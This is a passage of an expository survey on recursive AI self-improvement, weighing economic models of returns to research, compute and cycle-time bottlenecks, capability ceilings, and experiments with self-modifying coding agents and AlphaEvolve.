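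Tadepalli's calculation shows how the result depends on what is measured. The number of AI researchers that a given amount of hardware can support depends on the computation needed to run a model, but most earlier estimates used the computation needed to train one. Tadepalli therefore relies mainly on the computation needed to reach a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, which fell about 3.2-fold a year after subtracting improvements in hardware. Because this figure comes from the prices of a small set of openly available models over a short period, Tadepalli pools it with three estimates based on training, which lowers the rate to 2.5-fold. Research staff grew almost as fast, at about 2.4-fold a year, and the ratio is 1.07. Measuring research effort by the growth of AI chips instead would have lowered it to about 0.8.

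All the historical figures have a further problem, which is that efficiency rose while computing power was also rising, and some of the gains may have depended on that. Cunningham and colleagues discuss work by Hans Gundlach and co-authors, who found that new algorithms have helped large training runs much more than small ones. If this dependence were extreme, a better algorithm would be useless until the company had the computing power to exploit it, and a loop running on a fixed stock of chips would stall however good its ideas were. But researchers may have found algorithms suited to large runs because they were planning large runs. If chips stopped arriving, they (or the AI systems) could look for methods that work well on small runs, as academic laboratories already do. It is impossible to tell from the historical record which explanation is right, and the two have opposite implications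 for r at constant computing power.

Given all this, near-even odds that the software loop can sustain acceleration by itself seem reasonable, and the people who have worked on the question longest give similar estimates. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance at about 50%. Davidson and Houlden guess that a software intelligence explosion would have about a 60% chance of fitting more than three years of progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance of fitting in more than ten. These estimates are judgements informed by models that take r as an input.

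### Why r alone may not settle it

The ratio λ/β comes from a period when research staffs doubled about every ten months. Applying it to millions of AI researchers assumes that λ stays the same however large the workforce becomes. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that this assumption is implausible. He gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of engineers could do it in ten minutes, because it takes several rounds of improvement, and each has to be found, installed and tested before the next.

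In Trammell's model, useful research effort is limited by either the researchers or the tools for dividing up their work and combining the results, whichever is scarcer. He calls these tools parallelization technology and gives Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of AI agents as an example. If the tools improve at least as fast as the workforce grows, the standard result holds. If they lag behind the workforce but still improve faster than the technology being researched, an explosion happens more slowly. If they improve only enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation raises the growth rate once, with no lasting acceleration.

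So an r above 1 no longer shows that the loop explodes, though an r below 1 still means that it fades on fixed inputs. Trammell thinks that automating research would probably produce a technological explosion anyway. AI agents can share code and experiment logs without years of training, so the change from people to machines might bring a large one-time jump in how many researchers can usefully work together. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for the same length of time, to find the size at which extra agents mostly repeat each other's work. The result would be a better guide to λ than any history of human staffing.

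Tadepalli has a different objection to the model. If L = CA, then enough copies of a weak researcher can replace a brilliant one, and some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's alternative divides research into tasks and separates two kinds of AI progress, which are reducing the compute AI needs for tasks it can already do and extending the list of those tasks. With only the first, the tasks that only humans can do still hold up research, and with only the second, the same chips are spread over more work. Each kind of progress has its own returns ratio, and acceleration lasts only if both exceed 1.

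To measure how fast the list grows, Tadepalli uses the time horizon compiled by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task that a model completes successfully half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Given the distribution of lengths among METR's 96 test tasks, each doubling would automate about 60% of the work that still required people. The resulting ratio is 3.45, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22, so cost looks like the tighter constraint. This part of the estimate is shaky because it assumes that only a task's length makes it hard for AI, and that real research has the same mix of lengths as the test tasks.

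Tadepalli then drew 200,000 combinations of values from the plausible ranges, and 49% of them produced a self-sustaining acceleration. He warns against reading this as a probability. The more useful finding is that learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24% for all five other inputs together.

AI could also improve things other than software, and those improvements could sustain acceleration even if r for software alone is slightly below 1. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research fields that help one another, along with an economy that spends part of its output on more research. Suppose that a 1% advance in software speeds up software research by 0.8% and hardware research by 0.3%, and that a 1% advance in hardware speeds up hardware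 research by 0.8% and software research by 0.3%. Neither field can sustain acceleration alone, but if both advance by 1%, research in each gets 1.1% faster, so together they accelerate. In the paper's simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere led to infinite growth within six years. The paper describes this simulation as simple, and the feedback loops through factories and investment are slower than the one through code.

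Ord raises a different difficulty, that each trip round the loop takes time, which the smooth equations leave out.

### Where the loop stood in 2026

The derivation above assumed that AI did all the research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham and colleagues wanted a test that fit companies' actual situation, in which people and AI systems worked together. METR's *Notes* covered the paper in July 2026, and a later version is dated September. Its nine authors come from METR, Epoch AI and several universities.

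The paper uses elasticities, which measure the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another. Algorithmic efficiency affects its own improvement by two paths. On the direct path, which is Jones's, a 1% gain in efficiency changes the speed of further gains by (1 − β)%, which reflects how much harder the next ideas are to find. On the other path, called the core feedback loop, better algorithms produce more capable models, which speed up research. The paper multiplies the elasticities along each path and adds the results. Progress accelerates by itself if the total is above 1. In the fully automated model the total is p, so this test extends the earlier one to cases where people still do some of the research.

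The elasticities can also change over time. A loop can pass the test one year and fail it the next, producing a short burst of faster progress. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each take half the computing power, and AI improves one of them until it needs almost none. Overall efficiency doubles, then stops rising until someone improves the other process. Some gains also have a fixed limit. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can get at most twice as fast.

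To apply the test to data, the authors rearrange it:

returns to research × research effort gained from capability × capability gained from efficiency > 1

They take the returns to research as 1, because efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. For capability they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts the results of many AI tests on one scale. Past models gained about 4.5 points on it for each doubling of training computation, and they assume that doubling efficiency has the same effect. They have almost no direct evidence for the middle term, the effect of capability on research productivity, so they calculate how large it would have to be. Each extra point on the index has to raise research productivity by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point above Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had made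 its research 15% more productive.

The actual gain appears to have been smaller. Opus 4.8 scored 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. By 2026 Anthropic's engineers were estimating that Claude made them four times as productive, which works out to a gain of 9% a point. A gain of 15% a point would have required them to become more than nine times as productive. This means a doubling of efficiency was adding about 48% to research effort, while the next doubling required a 100% increase.

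The 9% is a high estimate. The authors think the engineers' fourfold figure is very likely too high. Research also needs computing power, so faster engineers don't speed it up by the same factor. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain would give 4.4% a point.

Changing just one of the other inputs can reverse this result. If efficiency has been rising tenfold a year, as Ho estimated in 2026, and research inputs are still only tripling, then r is about 2.1 and the threshold drops to roughly 7% a point, so 9% would exceed it. With the twofold productivity gain instead of the fourfold one, the loop would fall short again. The claim that the loop was too weak in 2026 is therefore a best guess from poor data. It's more believable than the opposite because even reaching 9% required taking the fourfold figure at face value.

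The authors also believe that each step in capability now helps research more than earlier steps did, a change that the average doesn't show. They compare the large gain in research productivity between GPT-4 and GPT-5 with the small one between GPT-1 and GPT-2. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight of the 16 points, it would be about 19% a point, which is above the threshold, but nobody knows how the gain was distributed. They therefore conclude that the loops are not yet strong enough for a self-sustaining acceleration but appear to be strengthening, and they don't rule out such an acceleration in the near future.

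Some experimental evidence suggests that spending on AI agents that do research runs into diminishing returns quickly. METR set agents to work on speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers use for a public speed contest. The agents found some improvements cheaply, then levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Spending on human contributors kept producing gains for longer, at around $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. Cunningham and colleagues compare this to picking apples, where the agents strip the low branches and can't reach the rest. A more capable model would find improvements that these agents can't, so the result is evidence of a limit on what more copies of an existing system can achieve, but it provides little evidence about that system's successors.

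An acceleration could also stay narrow, because the loop needs only the abilities that improve algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues think a near-term acceleration is more likely in these easily checked abilities, along with mathematics and other software work, than across the whole economy. A company's training methods might then improve extraordinarily fast while its models remained ordinary at messier work. Cunningham and colleagues allow that a narrow system could happen to find a learning method that spread the gains more widely.

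The companies already have much of the missing information. The paper recommends that they publish how fast their algorithmic efficiency is rising, how they divide research spending between staff, data and computing power, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. It reports finding no public data on spending on AI systems that do research, but OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to running coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. If total research effort grew much faster as a result and efficiency did not, then the returns to research were lower than the calculation assumed. Outsiders can't tell whether this happened without knowing what share OpenAI started from.

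## What could slow the loop: cycle time, computing power and human work

In smooth equations such as dA/dt = kA^p, a gain in efficiency immediately speeds up further gains, as though a company could use a better model before it had finished training it. In practice, researchers have to find an improvement, test it, train a model with it and start using that model before research gets any faster. Ord calls the time one cycle takes the generation time, a term he takes from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions.

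He compares the loop to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to get back to the microphone, so the volume rises in steps of that length. People often can't hear steps that short, so a continuous equation describes the noise well enough. But a step in AI research can last months or years, and a continuous equation then gives the wrong answer about how explosive the growth can be.

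### Cycle time

Let A_n be capability after n trips round the loop, and let T_n be the time that the nth trip takes. Each trip adds an amount that depends on current capability, so A_(n+1) = A_n + f(A_n). If f(A) = A², the continuous version of this equation reaches infinity in finite time. The version with steps also grows tremendously fast, with the number of digits in A roughly doubling on each trip, but after any finite number of trips A is still finite. To reach infinity, the loop would have to go round infinitely many times before some fixed date. Ord's theorem gives the exact condition:

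A reaches infinity in finite time if and only if A_n grows without bound and the sum T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + ... is finite.

So the cycles have to shorten fast enough that their total length is finite. Cycles of one year, half a year, a quarter, an eighth and so on add up to two years, but cycles of one year, half a year, a third, a quarter and so on have no finite total. If the total time is finite, capability can reach infinity within it even when each cycle adds less than the one before, provided the additions have no finite total. If the cycles shorten too slowly, capability can't reach infinity in finite time, however large the improvement per cycle. Yudkowsky's speed explosion, in which each doubling of computer speed took half as long as the last, meets both conditions, because the total time is finite and the gains in speed are not.

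Real cycles probably can't keep halving in length. Suppose each cycle doubles capability, the first takes twelve months, and each later one takes half as long as the one before. With no lower limit on cycle length, infinitely many cycles would fit into 24 months. If no cycle can be shorter than a month, the first four take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and every cycle after that takes one month. Capability then doubles twelve times a year, a 4,096-fold yearly gain. That rate is finite but far beyond anything AI companies have achieved.

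A minimum cycle time limits the loop's speed without stopping it. The limit depends on how long each cycle must take and how much it improves capability, and nobody knows either number. If each cycle doubles capability and takes at least three months, capability can grow at most 16-fold in a year. If the minimum is six months, it can grow at most fourfold, which is not much faster than the recent growth in algorithmic efficiency.

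Ord points out that AI research contains loops of very different lengths. An AI agent can rewrite its scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, in seconds. Improvements to pretraining take months to show results, and developing a successor to the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips might take decades. The quick loops can't sustain self-improvement alone, because each changes only a small part of the system and soon runs out of improvements if the rest stays the same. For example, an agent that keeps redesigning its scaffold still runs on the same model. Eth and Davidson considered the possibility that AI systems could also shorten their own training, but Ord expects training time to reach some minimum.

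He thinks an explosion might pass through four phases. At first, people do the research and capability grows exponentially at human speed. As AI takes over more of the work, the cycles get shorter and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once the cycles are as short as they can be, growth becomes exponential again, at machine speed. Finally, capability levels off near some ceiling. This sequence depends on each cycle multiplying capability by a constant factor. If each cycle adds only a constant amount, growth in the third phase is linear.

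The second phase would be easy to misread. Ord shows that growth rates that keep rising by equal steps, such as monthly improvements of 10%, 20% and then 30% in a company's models, never take capability to infinity, although the power-law equation from the previous section would suggest a curve heading there. He adds that no measurement over a limited period can confirm or rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve. Doubling time, the figure usually published, doesn't help much because it combines how long a cycle takes with how much it achieves. A cycle that doubles capability in one second has the same doubling time as one that quadruples it in two seconds. Ord therefore suggests requiring frontier companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

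Ord said in a July 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin that recursive self-improvement probably won't cause an intelligence explosion. But he warns in his paper that even a constant speed-up, with no acceleration, could be dangerously fast.

### When only part of the work speeds up

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl worked out how much a program gains when only part of it can be split among many processors. If a share p of the work becomes N times faster and the rest doesn't change, the whole becomes

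1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/N)

times faster. Suppose that a research project takes 100 hours, and AI makes 80 of them 12 times faster. Those 80 hours shrink to 6.7, the other 20 remain, and the project takes 26.7 hours. It's 3.75 times faster. Even if the 80 hours shrank to nothing, the project would still take 20 hours, so it can never be more than five times faster.

The slow part also changes what is worth improving. It took a fifth of the time at the start and takes three-quarters after the speed-up, so making the AI's share even faster would achieve little. This is one reason large gains in coding can occur alongside modest gains in research. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* lists "Imagining AI research is just programming" among the common mistakes about AI timelines.

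Amdahl's law applies to the stages of a cycle as well as to the tasks within it. If a six-month cycle consists of three months of research followed by three months of training, and AI makes the research 12 times faster, the cycle still takes three and a quarter months. To get below three months, the company has to shorten the training run by using more chips, a smaller model or a more efficient method.

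The cap on the speed-up rises as the slow share of the work shrinks. If AI learns to do half of the remaining 20 hours, the limit rises from fivefold to tenfold, and if only one hour in a hundred is left, it rises to a hundredfold. The last few per cent of the work therefore affect the limit more than all the rest. Whether Amdahl's law caps the loop or only delays it depends on whether AI can keep automating those last tasks. Some of them are human decisions, and others are experiments, which more thinking does not directly speed up.

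### Computing power for experiments

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls the need for experiments one of the strongest objections to an intelligence explosion driven by software alone. Millions of AI researchers would still have to share the same chips. Experiments already use most of the computing power budgeted for research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to training that didn't feed directly into a released product, and the other 10% went to final training runs.

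How much this matters depends on how well extra thinking can make up for scarce experiments. Researchers with more time might design each experiment better, choose more carefully which ones to run, or learn the same thing from a smaller one. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which is the percentage by which a firm changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute and a company responds by using 2% more compute per employee, σ is 2. When σ is above 1, the inputs are called substitutes, and plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarce one limits output. At zero, the company needs them in fixed proportions, like taxis and drivers.

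The table shows how useful research effort changes when a company multiplies its researchers but keeps the same chips. The calculation uses the standard formula and assumes that labour and compute are equally important at the start.

| σ | 10 times the researchers | 100 times | No limit on researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | No limit |

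The limit also depends on how much weight compute has at the start. With σ at 0.5, adding AI labour can at most double research effort if compute starts with half the total weight, but can raise it up to tenfold if compute starts with a tenth. A laboratory with plenty of chips and too few good researchers would gain a lot from AI labour before its chips held it back.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) work out what the feedback loop needs to sustain an explosion at different values of σ. If σ is above 1, returns to research, r, must exceed 1, which is the usual condition. If σ is exactly 1, r must exceed 1 divided by labour's weight in research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. With that weight, r would have to exceed 3, which is above every central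 estimate in the previous section. If σ is below 1, the loop can sustain an explosion on fixed chips only if ideas get easier to find as the field advances. In that case, a human staff of constant size could also produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

They then estimated σ using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. For each company and year, they compared research compute per employee with the ratio of wages to the rental price of chips, which gave them 27 observations. The estimate was 2.58, which means that compute and labour are strong substitutes and the loop can accelerate.

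But an AI company may care less about its total computing power than about how many experiments it can run near the size of its best models. Each of those experiments needs more computing power as the models grow. When Whitfill and Wu adjusted for this, the estimate fell to −0.10. Negative values are impossible in their model, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

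The two estimates point in opposite directions because they use different prices. A unit of computing power became much cheaper relative to a researcher's time, and companies bought far more of it per employee, as they would if computing power could substitute for researchers. But an experiment at the scale of a frontier model became more expensive relative to a researcher's time, because models grew faster than chip prices fell. Measured by the price of an experiment, the same spending suggests that companies can't do without experiments.

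Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024, that it was a third of training compute at every company in every year. The exact fraction doesn't affect the results, but the assumption that it never changed does. It implies that the number of frontier-sized experiments was constant for a decade, and they acknowledge that this could make their second estimate badly wrong. When they calculated the price of compute differently, their first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which is just low enough to indicate complements rather than substitutes.

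Later work hasn't settled the matter. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the 2025 findings inconclusive. They suggest that companies could give research teams random amounts of labour and compute and measure each team's progress. Since this would be expensive, they also propose asking research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, with twice the compute, and with twice both.

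One reply to the objection is that better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can test twice as many ideas. This works if researchers can keep learning from experiments of a fixed size, but not if experiments have to grow in step with frontier models. Those models benefit from the same efficiency gain, so experiments would have to grow by as much, and the chips could run no more of them than before.

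The crux is therefore how well small experiments predict large ones. If results at a thousandth of full size carry over reliably, a company can run a thousand times as many experiments. Whitfill and Wu show that a fixed advantage like this doesn't change whether the loop explodes. If AI researchers kept getting better at predicting large results from small experiments, however, each generation would get more out of the same chips. Nobody has measured whether they do. If they don't, and the second estimate is closer to the truth, research would speed up until chips limited it, and then go only as fast as their supply allowed.

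### Original insight

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) applies Amdahl's law to human judgement. A task consists of many decisions, and an AI agent can handle those that resemble what it already knows. A fixed share of the decisions are new, and a person has to specify the right outcome for those. People also have to break up the task, check the output and correct mistakes. The effort each of these takes grows in proportion to the size of the task, so doubling the task doubles the human effort, however good the agent is.

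Liang simulated how a better agent would change the amount of human effort needed when 30% of the decisions were new. People spent 0.84 units of effort per decision when the agent caught none of its own mistakes, and 0.36 when the agent was much more accurate and corrected 80% of its mistakes. Of that 0.36, 0.30 went to specifying the new decisions, which a better agent didn't reduce. Liang acknowledges that these figures illustrate the model and aren't evidence for it. The conclusion that effort grows in proportion to the size of the task follows almost directly from the model's assumptions.

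The assumptions could fail because automatic tests can replace human checking. They could also fail if an agent that learns during a task needs less help as it goes on. Human effort could then grow only with the logarithm of the task's size, and Liang regards this as the most likely way for the model to be proved wrong. The model also doesn't cover AI that sets its own goals, which is a large gap here because the self-improvement scenario is largely about AI systems that decide for themselves what to investigate.

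Liang's paper also claims that insights come in a chain, each building on the last, whether or not people do the research. As with Trammell's point about the robot factory, this limits how many researchers can usefully work at once, but not how fast each one thinks. AI systems that reason faster than people could therefore still move along the chain faster.

Tadepalli's model makes the opposite assumption, that the share of work only people can do keeps shrinking as AI improves. If that share is h, a fixed staff with unlimited AI labour can produce at most h^(−1/(1−σ)) times as much research as it would alone, where σ measures how well some research tasks can stand in for others. Even a modest ability to substitute other tasks for the human ones raises this limit considerably. If a fifth of the work is left to people, the limit is 5 times when σ is zero, as in Amdahl's law, and about 62 times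 at Tadepalli's central value of 0.61.

On his central estimates, each doubling of cumulative research raises this limit about elevenfold. In his simulations, human-only tasks were the sole obstacle to a self-sustaining acceleration in 7% of cases, and slow gains in efficiency were in 37%.

Liang treats the share of work that needs people as fixed for a given kind of task, while Tadepalli treats it as steadily shrinking. Neither tested this on real AI research, and other evidence is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which experts rated AI-generated research ideas highly compared with human ones, and a 2026 study of four attempts at autonomous research that found weaknesses in both taste and execution. If the human share settles at some level, it caps the loop's speed, but if it keeps shrinking, human work only delays the acceleration. Tadepalli's version seems more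 plausible for research problems with clear measures of success, and is much less plausible where good decisions are hard to tell from bad ones.

### Data and feedback

AI systems learn from examples and from feedback on their own attempts, and both could run short. Cunningham and colleagues report that researchers disagree about how much this matters. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues that most apparent algorithmic progress comes from better data. Anson Ho and co-authors argue that most algorithmic progress lets models get more out of the data they have, and that data therefore needn't become a bottleneck.

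How much better data can help the loop may depend on the stage of training. Filtering low-quality text out of a pretraining set improves a model once, because the text is then gone. Post-training is more promising for the loop, since it relies on practice problems and simulated workplaces that companies can keep producing and that AI systems could help design. A shortage of this kind of data would then last only until AI became good at making it.

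Feedback is harder to produce for tasks where no program can check the answer, and Ord suggests that performance on these tasks may level off. He writes that even with unlimited computing power, it isn't clear that today's training methods would produce models that do them well.

Within AI research, some changes are much harder to check than others. It takes minutes to test whether a change makes a model run faster on the same chips, but the weaknesses of a new architecture may appear only in a large training run. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect AI to help more with the first kind of problem than with the second. In one of Liang's formulas, for work in which 80% of the decisions are new, people spend 0.87 units of effort per decision if none of the results can be checked automatically and 0.18 if a program can check them all. The difference is this large mostly because Liang assumes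 that agents correct 80% of their errors when they have a test to run.

Scarce feedback is therefore unlikely to stop the loop where it is strongest, but it would limit which abilities the loop improves and slow any part of AI research whose results take a long time to judge.

### Chips, power and money

A software explosion by definition needs no new chips, so a chip shortage can't rule it out. But a shortage could slow progress by removing the growth that comes from additional computing power. Tadepalli uses an estimate that algorithms account for 46% of the growth in METR's time horizon and additional computing power for the rest. If the estimate is right and computing power stopped growing, the horizon's doubling time would rise from 131 days to about 285. Research on algorithms would have to become more than twice as fast to restore the earlier pace.

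If experiments are hard to replace, the supply of chips sets the speed of the whole loop. The world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, so a loop tied to it would still improve AI quickly, but it couldn't move much faster than the construction industry can build.

Investment in AI hardware can't keep growing indefinitely at its recent rate of about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate it would be 16 times as large after three years and nearly 100 times after five, while the world economy normally grows by a few per cent a year. Cunningham and colleagues mention the possibility that AI companies "run out of GDP" before AI has made the economy grow fast enough to pay for more hardware. Investors, not customers, still fund most of the companies' spending, so a loss of confidence could slow the growth in investment sooner.

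Politics may also slow the loop. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 data centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026, and projects worth $85 billion over three years, according to a report in The Economist that Cunningham and colleagues cite. They think that even small obstacles to releasing models would reduce revenue and so slow chip purchases.

AI could eventually relax these limits by designing better chips and automating the factories that make them. Forethought treats chip technology and chip production as two feedback loops, separate from the one in software. Those two loops are slower, so shortages of chips and power are best seen as delaying AI progress as a whole, possibly for years. The shortages might also cap the software loop, depending on how much research needs experiments, which is still unsettled.

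### Ceilings on capability

Only a ceiling would stop the loop for good. Ord lists several, some much higher than others. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn facts about the world, and it couldn't predict chaotic systems far ahead or win a game from a hopeless position. Any system is limited by the energy and matter within reach, which for a very long time means one star. Present methods may impose lower limits, because the best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may fall far short of the best possible algorithm. Training data might lack information that nobody has written down. The process could also stall even earlier because of some weakness in the AI that started it.

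Mathematically, an explosion need not end at the highest of these ceilings, with something close to perfect rationality, although people who discuss the scenario often assume it would. Explosions that started from different systems could end at different levels. One that stalled at the limits of neural networks might produce AI that far surpassed people at science but was nowhere near omniscient.

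Some measures of AI progress would not show a ceiling on what models can do. METR's time horizon could in principle go to infinity, but Ord explains that this would mean only that a model had become perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test. The model could still be worse than a person at learning from a few examples or having original ideas.

A ceiling on capability is also hard to detect in advance. The simplest equation for growth that levels off is dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K), where A is capability and K is the ceiling. At 1% of the ceiling, capability grows at 99% of the rate it would without one, and at 10%, it grows at 90% of that rate. A company watching its growth figures would see almost no sign of the ceiling until its systems were within a few doublings of it.

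## Ways a system could improve itself, and how far each has been shown

An AI system could improve itself by changing the software around its model, the model's weights, the algorithms that train it or the chips that run it. The surrounding software is the quickest and cheapest to change. The oldest detailed proposal is for a program that edits itself.

### Programs that rewrite their own code

In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that searches for improvements, but only after proving mathematically that the rewrite will be beneficial. If the proof's assumptions are right, every rewrite it makes will be beneficial.

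Such proofs are hard to find. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a coding agent that gains a new tool for running tests. No one can work out from axioms whether the tool will help, because that depends on the task and on how the underlying model was trained. A tool that suits one set-up may confuse the agent in another. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang prove that no general procedure can decide whether a program's change to itself is an improvement.

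Zhang, Hu and colleagues therefore replaced proof with testing. Their Darwin Gödel Machine starts from one coding agent, which consists of a language model (Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and a simple scaffold with two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. The agent reads the logs of its attempts at a coding test, proposes a new feature and writes it into its scaffold. The new version then attempts 10 coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the strongest versions attempt 200 in total.

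The system keeps every working version in an archive. When choosing which one to modify next, it favors versions with higher scores and fewer descendants, so a mediocre version can still lead to better ones. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than their own parents.

Over 80 rounds, the best score on SWE-bench, a test that uses problems from real software projects, rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks with two modifications under way at a time, so each round lasted roughly eight hours. The agent discovered improvements that a sensible programmer might add. It learned to view part of a file instead of the whole, replace a single passage of text, and make several attempts at a problem and have a model pick the best.

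Self-modification seems to have helped the agents keep improving. When the researchers had the original agent do all the editing, gains came early and then tapered off. But the agents could not change the procedure that chose which versions to modify, and the best of them scored below the leading commercial systems.

### A better scaffold around the same model

Later systems have mostly kept this design and improved the search. The 2026 survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges a version by how well its descendants perform, and Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools during a task.

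*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) changed the evidence an agent sees before it rewrites itself. Earlier agents looked at one failed attempt. The new agents can also compare their own attempts at two different tasks, which helps separate a lasting weakness from bad luck, or compare their attempt at a task with another agent's. With a fairly small Qwen model, 24 rewrites over about 40 hours raised the score on 60 Polyglot tasks from 51% to 93%. The Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 78% with the same number of rewrites and tests.

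An agent that solves 93% of a 60-task test can gain only about four more tasks, so this test can barely measure further progress. On SWE-bench the gain was ten percentage points, or six tasks out of 60. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the cost of the experiments limited the number of independent runs, and their figures suggest that results vary from run to run. A version with only one of the two new kinds of comparison scored 74.6%, lower than the 77.9% scored by the older method, which had neither.

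The improvements carried over to other tests. On SWE-bench Pro, which has larger and harder codebases, the scaffold that evolved on Polyglot raised the score from 16.7% to 26.7%. That gain is about a quarter of the gain on the tasks it evolved on.

None of these rewrites changed what the model had learned. A good scaffold helps a model use the abilities it already has, and the jump from 51% to 93% shows that a great deal of ability can go unused. But Ord's point that the gains run out if the model stays the same still applies. When Zhang, Hu and colleagues put their evolved scaffold around Anthropic's next model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the scaffold's SWE-bench score rose from 50% to 59.5%, but the Darwin Gödel Machine had not helped make that model. They considered letting agents rewrite the scripts that train a model, but left this for future work because of the computing power it would need.

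### Better algorithms and chip code

AlphaEvolve gets closer to improving the model itself. Google DeepMind introduced it in *AlphaEvolve* (2025) as an agent that searches for better algorithms. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) explains that a person has to supply a description of the problem, a simple working program, and an evaluator, which is code that scores any proposed solution. Google's Gemini models suggest changes to the program, the evaluator scores the results, and the best versions go into a database used for the next round of suggestions.

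One of AlphaEvolve's first discoveries was a rule for assigning jobs to machines, which recovers about 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing power. It also found a better way to divide up a matrix multiplication used to train Gemini, which made the operation 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. It sped up FlashAttention, a widely used piece of GPU code, by as much as 32.5%.

The 1% saving in training time is the most relevant figure here, because AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini and was therefore speeding up the training of its own models. Algorithmic efficiency grows threefold a year, so a 1% gain is worth only about three days of ordinary progress. The result also illustrates Amdahl's law. Since a 23% speedup of one operation saved only 1% of the total training time, that operation must have taken up about a twentieth of the total, and making it infinitely fast would have saved only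 about 5%.

Google DeepMind said AlphaEvolve's search took days, while expert engineers would have needed weeks. The full self-improvement loop takes much longer, because AlphaEvolve benefits only after Google has trained a new Gemini model and started using it.

By the following year AlphaEvolve was a standard tool inside the company. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), the system took two days to find better rules for which data to keep in fast memory, a job that had previously taken people months. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. These are the companies' own figures, and the update includes no newer figure for Gemini's training time.

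Comparing two days with several months may also leave out much of the human work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* describes experts who spent many months discovering the constraints and scoring rules that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how researchers used AlphaEvolve to design probes, small programs that examine a model's internal activity for safety purposes. AlphaEvolve closed about half of the gap in error between a simple probe and the best possible one. Between searches, people redesigned the task and worked out why results on fresh data lagged behind the scores that AlphaEvolve was optimising.

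A search like this can only be as good as its evaluator, so it suits problems that a program can score, including many in mathematics. Google DeepMind tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems, and it matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and beat it in 20%. One successor, DeepEvolve, also searches the scientific literature for ideas before it changes any code. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) reports that DeepEvolve improved on the starting algorithm in all nine of its test problems. The literature search makes its suggestions better informed, but someone still has to write the evaluator.

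### Training data and feedback

A model can also help train its successor by writing practice problems or sample answers. The next model then trains on those that pass a check. Unlike a new scaffold, this changes the weights, so each cycle takes at least as long as a training run.

The clearest success is in board games, where by 2017 a system had reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by playing against itself. The rules determined who had won, so the feedback was always correct, no matter how far the system surpassed human players.

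Language models rarely have such a reliable judge. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang review Self-Refine, a method in which a model criticises and revises its own answers, and report that the gains stop after a few rounds. Without outside feedback, revision often makes a model's reasoning worse. They also discuss model collapse, in which each generation of models trains on text from the previous one and the text becomes less varied. In one study, even a very small share of such text stopped larger training sets from improving performance.

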